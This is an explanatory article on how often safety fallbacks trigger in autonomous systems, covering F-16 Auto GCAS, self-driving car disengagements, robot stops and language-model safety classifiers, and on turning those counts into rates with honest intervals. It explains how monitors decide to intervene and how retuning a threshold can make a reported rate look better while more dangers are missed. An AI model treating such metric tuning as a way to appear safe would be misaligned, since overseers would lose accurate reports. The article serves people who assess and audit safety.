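# How often safety fallbacks trigger in deployed autonomous systems, and what the rates show

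## What a safety fallback is and what counts as a trigger

A safety fallback is the action an autonomous system takes when its normal operation looks unsafe. A self-driving car may pull over or hand control to a person, a drone may fly home, a factory robot may halt its arm, and a language-model service may withhold an answer or pass the request to a weaker model. Each time the fallback acts counts as one trigger. Some operators and regulators publish trigger counts, which people use to judge how safe a system is, but many operators publish none.

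*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on designing safety fallbacks, opens with a trigger that took place over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet went into a dive and fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while an instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio for the student to recover. At about the third shout, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which had been on the jets for less than two years, rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

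The pilot was the primary policy, meaning whoever or whatever does the task in normal operation. The monitor was a computer that kept predicting whether a recovery would still clear the terrain, and the fallback was the roll and pull-up. A human pilot can be called a policy here because the design works the same way with a neural network at the controls.

Systems in every sector have the same three parts, though sometimes one person or device fills two roles. In a test car, the driving software is the primary policy, and the safety driver is both monitor and fallback. In a language-model service, the model writes the answer, a classifier (a second, usually smaller model) checks it, and the fallback is a refusal or a switch to another model. Engineers call this arrangement run time assurance, a safety filter or a shield, among other names.

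Engineers add a monitor and a fallback because they often cannot prove that the primary policy is safe. Commercial aviation requires evidence of safety against any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, and neural networks are often too complex for such a proof. The monitor and the fallback are much simpler, so engineers can verify them and then update the primary policy without repeating that verification. Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the primary policy itself.

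### One cycle, step by step

In a vehicle the three parts run through the same cycle many times a second. The primary policy looks at the current state *s* and proposes an action *a*. The monitor scores that proposal with a number, the safety margin Δ(*s*, *a*), and compares it with a threshold Δ_min. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, give the usual rule, which in words is:

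If Δ(*s*, *a*) > Δ_min, carry out *a*. Otherwise carry out the fallback's action, *a*_safe.

Most of the difficulty is in the score, which has to reflect whether the fallback would still work after the proposed action. A monitor that checked only for a collision in progress would act too late. For example, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash.

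A car heading straight at a wall can stop in time only if its speed is at most *v* = √(2*bd*), where *b* is the braking deceleration and *d* is the distance to the wall. With braking of 5 metres per second squared and 40 metres of road, the limit is 20 metres per second, so a car doing 19 does not trigger the fallback. If the engineers assume braking of only 4 to allow for a wet road, the limit falls to about 18, and the same car at the same speed does trigger it.

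Real systems rarely have such a simple formula, so many monitors use simulation instead. The monitor predicts where the proposed action would leave the system a moment later, then predicts what the fallback would do from there. It allows the action only if the whole predicted path stays within the safety limits and ends in a state known to be safe. That state could be a standstill for a car, or a holding circle for an aeroplane, which cannot stop in the air.

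A safety layer can also have an action revised, which falls between passing it and replacing it. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for self-driving cars in which the safety layer first sends the violated limits back to the driving software and requests a new action. It imposes its own action only if the second proposal also fails. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) applies the idea to conversation with a hypothetical example, in which the filter changes an assistant's reply so that it specifies a microwave-safe bowl. This could count as a trigger, because the monitor found a danger and the reply changed as a result, but a service that counts only blocked replies would leave it out.

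### Simplex, and two ways of stepping in

The design goes back to the computer scientist Lui Sha and is usually cited to Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the paper's architecture, Simplex, as a switch between a high-assurance subsystem and a high-performance one that combines the safety of the first with the features of the second. The name appeared slightly earlier, in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998), which Sha co-wrote. That paper presented Simplex as a way to change a control system's software safely while the system is running.

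Sha illustrates the idea with two sorting programs. A fast but unproven program sorts a list, and a simple check tests the result. If the result is wrong, a slow program that has been proven correct sorts the list instead. The output is always right, and the slow program sets the minimum performance.

Simplex replaces the proposed action, while a newer family of methods adjusts it. With these methods, the computer finds the action closest to the policy's proposal that still satisfies the safety constraints. Formally, it minimises the squared distance ‖*u* − *u*_des‖², where *u* is the adjusted action and *u*_des is the proposed one. If the driving software accelerates too hard towards a slower car, a Simplex system might brake, while an adjusting system would reduce the acceleration only as much as the constraints require. Hobbs and colleagues note that abrupt switching can wear out machinery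 and make the ride unpleasant. Adjustment is smoother but generally needs more computation.

Whether a fallback switches to a safe action or only corrects the original one affects how triggers are counted. A switch leaves a clear record, but most people would not call a 1% correction to a steering command a trigger, even though the monitor intervened. Cao and colleagues blend the original action *a* with the safe action *a*_safe, executing (1 − λ)*a* + λ*a*_safe, where the weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the risk grows. Anyone counting triggers in such a system would have to decide how large λ must be for the fallback to count as triggered.

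Counting triggers requires a rule even when the fallback simply switches on and off. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the warning condition clears, so it may switch back and forth and can log many triggers for a single hazard. A latched system keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition holds. Auto GCAS, for example, is latched and holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Hobbs and colleagues describe one way to avoid the counting problem, which is to add up the seconds or time steps during which the fallback is in control.

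### The four outcomes

A trigger can be right or wrong, and so can silence. An occasion on which the fallback was in fact needed to prevent harm is a demand, which gives four cases:

| | Fallback triggered | Fallback stayed quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **Needed** | Correct trigger: the F-16 pulls out of its dive | Missed demand: the aircraft flies into the ground |
| **Not needed** | Nuisance trigger: the aircraft pulls up with no ground ahead | Correct silence: an ordinary flight |

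Designers have to balance false alarms against missed dangers, and the right balance depends on the machine. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, so the engineers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. Elevator doors need the opposite balance, because failing to notice a person in the doorway is serious, while a false alarm is a minor problem when people can usually take the stairs.

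Deciding whether a fallback was needed also means judging whether a crash would have happened without it. The Auto GCAS engineers based their criterion on a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started the recovery when they felt they had to. Under that criterion, an activation does not count as a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the point at which a recovery would scrape the ground.

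How often a fallback triggers depends partly on the monitor, and simulations can show this by running the same scene under different monitors. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three monitors on a simulated robot in a narrow corridor with a moving obstacle and a side pocket it can retreat into. The monitors left the primary policy's action unchanged on 28.8%, 55.3% and 87.5% of steps, and the robot reached its goal only with the third. The primary policy and backup manoeuvre were the same throughout, so the extra interventions came from the monitor and not from worse driving. The two stricter monitors counted an action as safe only if a retreat to the pocket would work immediately or almost immediately, while the third also accepted a retreat that would become possible later. In a highway version, the two stricter monitors forced an unnecessary lane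 change even though the car's own lane was clear. The percentages are averages over five simulated trials each, so their exact values should not carry much weight.

Public figures usually give only the total of the table's "triggered" column, which combines warranted triggers with nuisance triggers. Two fleets could therefore each report ten triggers even if one caught all ten of the demands it met, while the other caught only five of ten and had five nuisance triggers. Missed demands show up in crash records, if anywhere, so a low trigger count may be bad news. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that fewer interventions can save money while withholding help that a robot needed. Nuisance triggers, in contrast, inflate the count. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave a similar reason in its *Final Statement of Reasons* for abandoning its disengagement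 reports, which had mixed precautionary and routine takeovers with real failures.

### Five kinds of event

Even the triggered column mixes events that have little in common. The most familiar is a takeover by someone present, such as a safety driver grabbing the wheel. How often that happens depends on both the car and how nervous the driver is.

A request for remote advice is a much milder event, because the vehicle keeps driving itself while a person elsewhere answers a question or suggests a route. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026) defines this role separately from that of a remote driver, who steers and brakes from a distance. Wrong advice can still be dangerous. A preliminary report by the US accident investigator, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin that stopped for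 a school bus on 12 January 2026. The car sent a message asking a remote agent whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out. There was no crash. A log of remote requests would record one trigger but not that the answer was wrong.

Automatic stops are another group of fallbacks. A car that cannot or should not continue is meant to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state. The factory equivalent is a protective stop, after which a robot can resume work without an emergency reset. Stopping is not always safe. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that when a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic. California's new rules use a narrower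 term, immobilization, for a driverless car that is stuck in an active lane until someone retrieves it or drives it away, in person or remotely.

An automatic avoidance maneuver, like the F-16's pull-up, avoids the danger and then lets the vehicle continue. In cars, these maneuvers are hard to count from outside because hard braking may come from a separate safety layer or from the primary policy driving sensibly. California now collects hard braking events as a separate metric, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

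In AI services, the fallback is to block or reroute the output. Nothing physical has to stop, and the user can rephrase the request and try again, so one person with one purpose may trigger the fallback several times in a minute.

A single car journey shows how much the count can depend on which event is chosen. Near an elementary school in Santa Monica, a student got out of a queuing car and crossed the road quickly between two vehicles. A Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked, struck the student and stopped in its lane. The student fell, then walked to the curb. A remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to move to the curb, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*.

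| What the count includes | Triggers on this trip |
|---|---|
| Takeovers by a person in the car | 0 |
| Immobilizations | 0, provided the car drove itself to the curb |
| Remote advice | 1 |
| Automatic avoiding actions | 1, or 0 if the braking counts as ordinary driving |
| Automatic stops | 1, or 0 if the halt counts as part of the braking |
| All of the above | 1 to 3 |

The single entry for remote advice also depends on wording. A count of cars' requests would include it only if the car had asked for help, while a count of agents' instructions would include it either way. The collision is in none of these rows because it belongs in the crash reports.

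## How to turn trigger counts into a rate

A trigger rate is the number of triggers divided by exposure, which is the amount of operation in which a trigger could have happened. Ten triggers in a week and ten in a year are the same count but very different rates. Dividing by exposure can also change the direction of a trend. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that the monthly count of autonomous vehicle incidents rose very slightly over time, while the number per million autonomous miles fell. Neither trend was statistically distinguishable from no change. The mileage data covered only California and only four of the roughly twelve years of incidents, so the result is weak evidence about the industry.

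### Choosing the denominator

The denominator can be distance, time, trips, machine cycles, requests or users. The best choice is usually the one that the risk grows with. In aviation that is the number of flights. Boeing's accident summary for 2025 divides accidents by departures, and its breakdown by phase of flight shows why. From 2016 to 2025, 35% of fatal accidents on commercial jets happened during landing, which takes up about 1% of a 1.5-hour flight. Only 10% happened during cruise, which takes up 57%. Per minute, landing was roughly 200 times as dangerous as cruising. An airline that switched to longer flights would therefore improve its rate per hour without becoming any safer. An earlier edition, *2004 Statistical Summary* (2005), reports that accidents correlate more strongly with departures than with flight hours, passenger miles or the number of aeroplanes in service.

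Measuring disengagements per hour instead of per mile can reverse the ranking of two companies' test cars. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) used figures from California's disengagement reports, which were 11,154 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 5,205 for GM Cruise. The paper converted miles into hours because it was about staffing a remote support centre, where the workload depends on calls per hour. Cruise tested only in downtown San Francisco, where traffic is slow. If Waymo's cars averaged, say, 30 miles per hour and Cruise's averaged 10, Waymo would have gone about 372 hours between disengagements and Cruise about 520. Cruise ranks ahead per hour whenever Waymo's cars average more than about 2.1 times the speed of Cruise's.

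AI services have to choose whether to calculate a trigger rate per user or per message. The same choice arises in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how often conversations show signs of distress, not how often fallbacks trigger. Signs of suicidal planning and signs of emotional reliance on the chatbot each appeared among about 0.15% of weekly users. But suicidal signs appeared in 0.05% of messages, and signs of emotional reliance in 0.03%. Definitions may explain some of that gap, because the suicide figure for messages includes implicit signs, while the one for users includes only explicit ones. A per-user rate also counts each person once, however many messages they send.

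### How uncertain a count is

Even a perfect log leaves some uncertainty, because chance affects how many triggers happen in any one month. Statisticians usually handle this with the Poisson model, which assumes that triggers happen independently of each other and at a constant average rate. If the true average is μ triggers per month, the chance of seeing exactly *k* of them is:

P(*k*) = μ^*k* e^(−μ) / *k*!

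Suppose a fleet logs ten triggers in a month. The 95% interval contains the values of μ that are reasonably compatible with that count. According to statistics notes from McGill University, the lower limit is the average at which ten or more triggers would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the average at which ten or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. These limits are 4.8 and 18.4.

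In practice nobody has to solve for these limits, because the CDC, the US public health agency, publishes a table of multipliers for counts from 1 to 99. Its multipliers give these ranges:

| Triggers counted | True averages compatible with the count (95%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 50 | 37 to 66 |
| 99 | 80 to 121 |

Dividing the count and both limits by the exposure gives the rate and its interval. Ten triggers in 200,000 miles make 5 per 100,000 miles, with an interval from 2.4 to 9.2. Intervals this wide make it hard to compare fleets. If two fleets with the same underlying rate drove the same distance and had 30 triggers between them, the split would be at least as uneven as 10 and 20 about 10% of the time.

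The interval also assumes that the count is right. Many events must first be found in driving logs. *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023), a paper from Waymo, describes a process in which software flags candidate events and human reviewers remove the false ones. The rate will be too high if false events remain and too low if the software misses real ones.

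Reviewers may also have time to check only a sample, so the analysts scale the result up. Suppose the software flags 1,000 candidates and reviewers check 200 of them. They pass 40 on to experts, who check 20 and confirm 5. The experts checked half of the cases passed to them, and the reviewers checked a fifth of the candidates, so the estimate is 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 real events. This estimate is correct on average, but it is based on only five confirmed cases, so an interval that treated it as a count of 50 would be much too narrow.

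The Waymo paper used simulations to test three ways of computing the interval. When events were rare and reviewers had checked only a small share, the 90% intervals from two standard methods contained the true rate as little as 60% of the time. A more cautious method's intervals contained it 97% of the time but were up to three times as wide. The rare-event case matters because Waymo's most important categories typically have fewer than five to ten events each.

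If a fleet records no triggers, its true rate may still be above zero, and the rule of three gives an upper bound. If the true rate is *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a trigger is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so the 95% upper bound is about 3/*n* per mile. For a fleet that drives 30,000 miles without a trigger, the bound is about one per 10,000 miles.

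The rule is common in drug safety. When a trial finds no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. The same questions apply to triggers, since a switched-off monitor also produces a count of zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, another drug-safety paper, notes that the rule also works for subgroups. If only 3,000 of the fleet's 30,000 miles were at night, the upper bound for night driving is one per 1,000 miles, ten times the bound for all driving.

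Very rare events require very long distances under the rule of three. *Certified Control* (2021) cites 275 million miles as the distance needed to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, who have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. This figure assumes no deaths over that distance and matches the rule of three, since 3 divided by 275 million is about 1.1 per 100 million.

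As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the 95% means that a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time if the rate were above the bound. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound. To get that probability, an assessor has to start from a prior belief about the rate and update it with the test results.

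### When the Poisson model fails

Real triggers often come in clusters, which breaks the assumption of independence. For example, Waymo (2026) reported to California's Public Utilities Commission that its fleet of 829 cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area affected by the San Francisco power failure between noon and 11 p.m. on 20 December 2025. A Poisson interval around that count, about 1,517 to 1,673, looks very precise but assumes the stops were independent.

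But the stops were not independent, because one could lead to others. Cars at dark signals were sending requests to remote staff for confirmation before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the spike in requests created a backlog, which delayed some answers and added to congestion. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford's law school (Stanford CIS) noted that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. For an estimate of next year's stops, the outage is closer to one event than to 1,593.

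*Applying the compound Poisson process model to the reporting of injury-related mortality* (Kegler, 2007) gives a correction for clustering. It was developed for violent deaths, where one incident can have several victims, but it also applies to triggers. An analyst groups the triggers into incidents, squares the number of triggers in each incident, adds up the squares, and divides the sum by the total number of triggers. The result is the factor by which the variance grows. If every incident has one trigger, the factor is 1 and the variance stays the same.

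In Kegler's example, 25 incidents had 31 victims, and the correction made the interval about 19% wider. Large clusters widen it much more. If a fleet has 100 separate triggers in a year and another 100 during one outage, the uncorrected interval for the total of 200 runs from about 174 to 230, while the corrected one runs from about 75 to 536.

Kegler also tested both kinds of interval in simulations with up to four victims per incident. The uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true rate as little as 85% of the time, while the corrected ones stayed close to 95%. The correction assumes that the incidents themselves follow a Poisson model, so it does not account for a rate that changes over time.

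Software releases often cause such changes. Zhao and colleagues point out that the rate stays constant only if the system is finished and its operating conditions don't change. A new release can raise the failure rate sharply even after years of improvement, and a forecast from the old trend would not reflect this until failures started to occur. *Certified Control* argues that any change to the code invalidates the evidence from earlier miles. Most operators update too often to start collecting evidence again after each release. Reporting each version separately is a reasonable compromise, but each version then has fewer triggers, which widens every interval.

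The overall rate can also change because the mix of easy and hard driving changes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that disengagement reports did not record which types of road the cars used, although highway driving probably produces fewer disengagements than driving on crowded city streets. Suppose a car triggers its fallback once per 10,000 miles on highways and ten times per 10,000 miles in the city. With half its miles on each, its overall rate is 5.5 per 10,000 miles. If the company moves to 90% highway driving, the rate falls to 1.9, although the car drives as it did before. Even if the car triggered its fallback 50% more often on both types of road, the overall rate would still fall, to about 2.9. Separate rates for highways and city streets would show the increase.

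### Splitting the rate into its parts

Even a rate with a sensible denominator and an honest interval still depends on both the primary policy and the monitor. Three numbers separate their effects. They refer to a single situation, which could be an intersection, a robot cycle or a request to a chatbot:

- *p* is the chance that the situation contains a demand, a real need for the fallback.
- *s* is the chance that the monitor catches a demand when there is one.
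- *f* is the nuisance rate, the chance that the monitor triggers the fallback when there is no demand.

A trigger can happen in two ways. Either there is a demand and the monitor catches it, which has probability *ps*, or there is no demand and the monitor acts anyway, which has probability (1 − *p*)*f*. Adding them gives:

Trigger rate = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Missed demands, which the trigger rate leaves out, have probability *p*(1 − *s*).

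Now take two systems whose monitors both catch 99% of demands. System A has a good primary policy and a jumpy monitor, with a demand in one of every 10,000 situations and a nuisance rate of one in 1,000. System B has a worse primary policy and a calmer monitor, with a demand in one of every 1,000 situations and a nuisance rate of one in 10,000. Over a million situations, they would produce on average:

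| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Demands | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct triggers | 99 | 990 |
| Nuisance triggers | 1,000 | 100 |
| **All triggers** | **1,099** | **1,090** |
| Share of triggers that are correct | 9% | 91% |
| Missed demands | 1 | 10 |

Systems A and B both trigger about 1.1 times per 1,000 situations, so their published rates would look the same. But B gets into danger ten times as often as A and misses ten times as many demands. More data would not help much. Under the Poisson model, telling the two trigger rates apart would take roughly 100 million situations with each system, and A, the safer system, would have the slightly higher rate.

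The low share of correct triggers in system A is an example of the base-rate effect. When demands are rare, even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms, because safe situations far outnumber dangerous ones. OpenAI makes the same point about its detection of distress, comparing it to a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If such a test caught 99% of cases and wrongly flagged 1% of healthy people, it would flag about 100 healthy people for every sick one.

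As the primary policy improves and demands become rarer, a smaller share of triggers is correct. With system A's monitor, about half of all triggers are correct when one situation in 1,000 contains a demand. The share falls to 9% at one in 10,000 and to 1% at one in 100,000. When demands are already rare, reducing them further barely changes the trigger rate. If system A's engineers made demands ten times rarer, its trigger rate would fall by only about 8%, because nuisance triggers would remain.

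Changing the monitor's threshold has a much larger effect on the rate. Suppose the engineers make system A's monitor less sensitive, so that the nuisance rate falls to one in 10,000 and the monitor catches 90% of demands instead of 99%. The trigger rate drops by 83%, which would look like a large improvement in a public report, but missed demands rise from 1 to 10 per million situations.

The formula gives a rate per situation, but most operators count miles or hours. Multiplying by the number of situations per mile converts it to a rate per mile. A car that moves from a quiet suburb to a dense city centre crosses more intersections per mile, so its rate per mile can rise even if *p*, *s* and *f* all stay the same.

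### What a published rate should state

A published rate needs at least six pieces of information before anyone can interpret it:

- **Event definition:** what counts as one trigger, and whether repeated triggers from the same hazard count separately.
- **Exposure:** the number of miles, hours, cycles or requests, ideally split by how difficult they were.
- **Period:** the start and end dates, with outages and other clusters marked.
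- **Software version:** which release was running, with separate counts if there were several.
- **Monitor threshold:** the setting at which the fallback acts, and any change to it during the period.
- **Interval:** the range of true rates compatible with the count, with a correction if triggers clustered.

Waymo's figures for the San Francisco outage meet some of these requirements. The filing gives a definition, a period and the number of cars, but no mileage for the affected area, so readers cannot calculate a rate per mile. The number of dark traffic signals crossed would not work as the denominator either. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 that day, but that number includes only successful crossings, and some of the 1,593 stops had nothing to do with dark signals. Waymo also says that without an expert review of each stop, it cannot always be certain that the car needed the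 help it received.

A complete statement of a rate can be short, as in this invented example: "From 1 January to 31 March, cars running version 4.2 made 10 automatic stops of at least two minutes in 200,000 driverless city miles. That is 5 per 100,000 miles (95% interval 2.4 to 9.2). No two stops shared a cause, and the monitor's threshold did not change."

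## Takeovers in test cars with a safety driver

When companies test self-driving cars on public roads, they usually put a safety driver at the wheel, a trained person who watches the car and takes over when something looks wrong. From 2014 until April 2026, California required companies with test permits to report these takeovers, which its rules called disengagements, every year. Each report gave the number of disengagements and the miles driven, so readers could calculate a rate.

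### How a takeover became a disengagement

Either the car or the driver can start a disengagement. The car's software may detect a fault in itself and switch off, which helps only if the fault is real and someone is ready to drive. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, describes an October 2021 case in which a diagnostic check in a Pony.ai test car appears to have mistaken a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's location. The driving system shut down, causing the car to hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds.

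The driver may also take over without a warning from the car. Companies typically tell safety drivers to take over whenever they have doubts, according to Robohub's *California publishes robocar intervention reports*, and both drivers and companies differ in what they count as a doubt.

The company then had to decide whether the takeover was reportable. For a car with a safety driver, the old definition in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* covered two kinds of deactivation: those that followed a detected fault in the self-driving system, and those in which the driver had to take control immediately to keep the car safe. Whether a failure was detected is a fairly technical question, but deciding whether safety required a takeover means judging what would have happened if the driver had done nothing.

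Some companies use simulation to check whether a takeover was necessary. Engineers replay the takeover, let the simulated car continue without the driver, and see whether it gets into trouble. Google's project, which became Waymo, was already doing this in 2017. The Robot Report, a trade publication, notes that each company sets its own definition of a disengagement, and that a simulation may show the driver's worry was unfounded.

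This kind of filtering can greatly change the reported rate. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles with 50 takeovers, 40 of which were unnecessary because the car would have driven safely without them. A company that reports every takeover has 2,000 miles per disengagement, while one that reports only the other ten has 10,000. The second figure is more useful because it is closer to how often the car needed the driver, but it depends on the company's own simulator to identify those cases.

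The definition excluded missed demands and takeovers that safety did not require, such as one at the end of a shift. Companies decided whether to report borderline cases. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, left a takeover at a red light out of its report, according to *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018*, a copy on techyes.pages.dev of an article from The Verge.

When the California DMV abandoned its disengagement reports, it wrote that they had covered any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. The text of the rule is narrower, so a company that followed it would have reported different numbers for the same driving than one that followed the DMV's description.

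### The last annual figures

The final reports cover December 2024 to November 2025. Companies with test permits drove more than 9 million miles in that period, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). They drove about 4.5 million the year before, including about 553,000 driverless miles, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Most of the growth came from driverless tests, which had no safety driver who could take over and reached 4.192 million miles in the final year.

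Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, published the DMV's figures for three companies in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. The last column below adds the 95% Poisson interval for each count, converted into miles.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 39,000 to 99,000 |
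| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 16,600 to 22,400 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 570 to 735 |

The three companies' miles add up to about 4.7 million. That is close to the statewide total minus driverless test miles, so the table probably covers only cars with a safety driver.

Zoox went about three times as far between disengagements as Waymo, and the intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the table does not show that Zoox has the better driving system, because the two companies may have tested on different roads and reported different events.

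Zoox's disengagement rate has also changed a lot. It reported 20 disengagements in 155,125 miles in 2021, according to techyes.pages.dev's *California autonomous cars miles disengagement waymo cruise 2021*. That is one per 7,756 miles. In 2023 it averaged 177,602 miles per disengagement, almost three times its 2025 figure.

A Consumer Watchdog headline claimed that Nuro's cars could not drive 700 miles without a person stepping in, which misreads an average as a limit. If disengagements happened at random with an average gap of 646 miles, about a third of the gaps would be longer than 700 miles. The counts come from the DMV, but the group had a reason to present them unfavourably, since it published them while criticising a ballot measure by Uber, Nuro's partner, that would limit liability for driverless cars.

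### Nuro's drop from 2,044 miles to 646

Nuro's disengagement rate roughly tripled from 2024 to 2025. In 2024 its cars had 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles, or one per 2,044 miles. In 2025 they had 244 in 157,561 miles, or one per 646 miles.

Chance alone does not explain the change in Nuro's disengagement rate. The 95% interval for 2024 is about 1,690 to 2,500 miles per disengagement, far above the 2025 interval of 570 to 735. The rate per mile in 2025 was 3.2 times the 2024 rate, with an interval from 2.5 to 4.0. At the 2024 rate, Nuro would have had about 77 disengagements in 2025 instead of 244.

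One faulty software release can cause many takeovers, and such clustering would widen these intervals. Under Kegler's correction for clustered events, though, the two years' figures would be consistent with a constant rate only if disengagements typically came in groups of about 25.

Something real probably changed, but it may have been harder roads rather than worse software. Nuro was preparing for a robotaxi service in San Francisco with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, which would be a reason to test more in dense traffic. Suppose its cars had one disengagement per 5,000 miles on easy roads and one per 500 miles on hard roads in both years. If the share of miles on hard roads rose from 16% to 75%, the average distance between disengagements would fall from about 2,050 miles to about 645, which would reproduce the whole drop with no change in how the cars drive.

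Nuro also drove 53,000 fewer miles, a 25% drop, and it may have cut mostly easy ones. This can explain only part of the change. Even if all those miles had been free of disengagements, removing them from the 2024 record would have lowered the average only to about 1,530 miles.

Nuro may have been testing a new vehicle through its partnership with Lucid, and the software might have needed time to adjust to different sensors and brakes. New safety drivers may have been quicker to take over, or managers may have told them to be more careful. Nuro may also have started reporting events that it previously left out, or the system may actually have become worse.

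Readers can check some of these explanations in the reports. Companies filled in one row per event on the DMV's form, the *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement*, giving the date, the vehicle, the type of road, the cause, and whether the system or a person started the takeover. Those rows would show whether takeovers clustered in one month or one car, and whether the share started by drivers rose.

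The road explanation is harder to check. Companies gave the road type for each disengagement, but they had to report only each car's total miles per month. Nobody can calculate Nuro's rate on city streets from those totals, because they don't list city miles separately.

Other companies' figures have swung even more. Apple's test cars went from about one mile per disengagement in 2018 to 118 in 2019, according to Claims Journal (2020), while the company sharply cut its test miles. The figure reached about 144 in 2020, as Sherwood News' *Waymo leads way on autonomous vehicles* reports, and fell to about 20 in 2021. Waymo's rate also got worse in 2021 as it expanded. Nuro reported about 1,030 miles per disengagement in 2018, so its figures, taken at face value, would mean that its cars drove worse in 2025 than in 2018.

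### The dispute over the measure

Companies that test to improve their cars look for situations the cars handle badly. In a report quoted by Consumer Watchdog, Cruise explained why it tested in San Francisco: "We drive here because by doing so we get better faster." A company that wanted a low takeover rate could instead drive easy miles in California and test the hard cases in another state, where the reporting rule did not apply.

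The measure may also have given managers a reason to prefer safety drivers who wait longer before taking over. A driver should take over when in doubt, and an unnecessary takeover interrupts testing for only a few seconds, but each one might also make the company look worse in public. The published figures don't show whether, or how often, companies acted on this incentive.

Waymo's record shows how little the rate can reflect a company's progress. In 2019 Waymo reached 13,219 miles per disengagement and Cruise about 12,200, up from 11,154 and 5,205 the year before, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*, another copy of a Verge article. Cruise has since closed its robotaxi service. Waymo's 2025 figure, 19,234, is only about 45% higher than its 2019 figure. In 2019 its main robotaxi service was limited to an area around Phoenix,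 but by September 2025 it was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California.

A likely reason is that the reports no longer covered the easier driving. Once a company had a deployment permit, it did not have to report disengagements on the miles it drove under that permit. According to the Assembly's paper, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers. Its 3.3 million test miles in the final year were a small part of its driving and probably included much of the driving it did not yet trust to the public service. A bill in the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session would have extended the reports to deployed cars, but the exemption was still in force when the last data came out.

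The exemption left out the operations with the most serious consequences. Cruise announced a good rate for 2020, one reportable disengagement per 28,520 miles, according to The Robot Report. In October 2023, another driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person about 20 feet. Cruise lost its permits for driverless operation after claims that it had misrepresented the crash to the DMV. A takeover rate from cars with safety drivers is very little help in predicting what a car will do after a collision when nobody is at the wheel.

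The DMV states in its final release that the reports are not designed for comparing companies, though most readers used them that way. It had attached a similar warning to the 2018 data.

The main argument for the reports was that nothing better existed. In 2020, Claims Journal described them as the only standardized public measure of the technology in the United States, but noted that industry leaders and academics doubted their reliability. Companies could not stop reporting when their results were poor, as they can with voluntary figures, and the DMV moved to suspend the permits of some that failed to file.

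How much can be concluded from takeover rates depends on how far apart they are. Waymo reported 11,000 miles per takeover in the same year that Apple reported one mile, and differences in roads and definitions probably don't explain the whole gap. Those differences alone could easily explain a factor of three, like the one between Zoox and Waymo in 2025. The descriptions of individual events were often more informative than the rates because they included causes that an engineer could compare from year to year.

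### What replaced the reports in April 2026

New rules took effect in California on 28 April 2026 and ended disengagement reporting. Companies now report four other measures in addition to crashes. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out who must report what:

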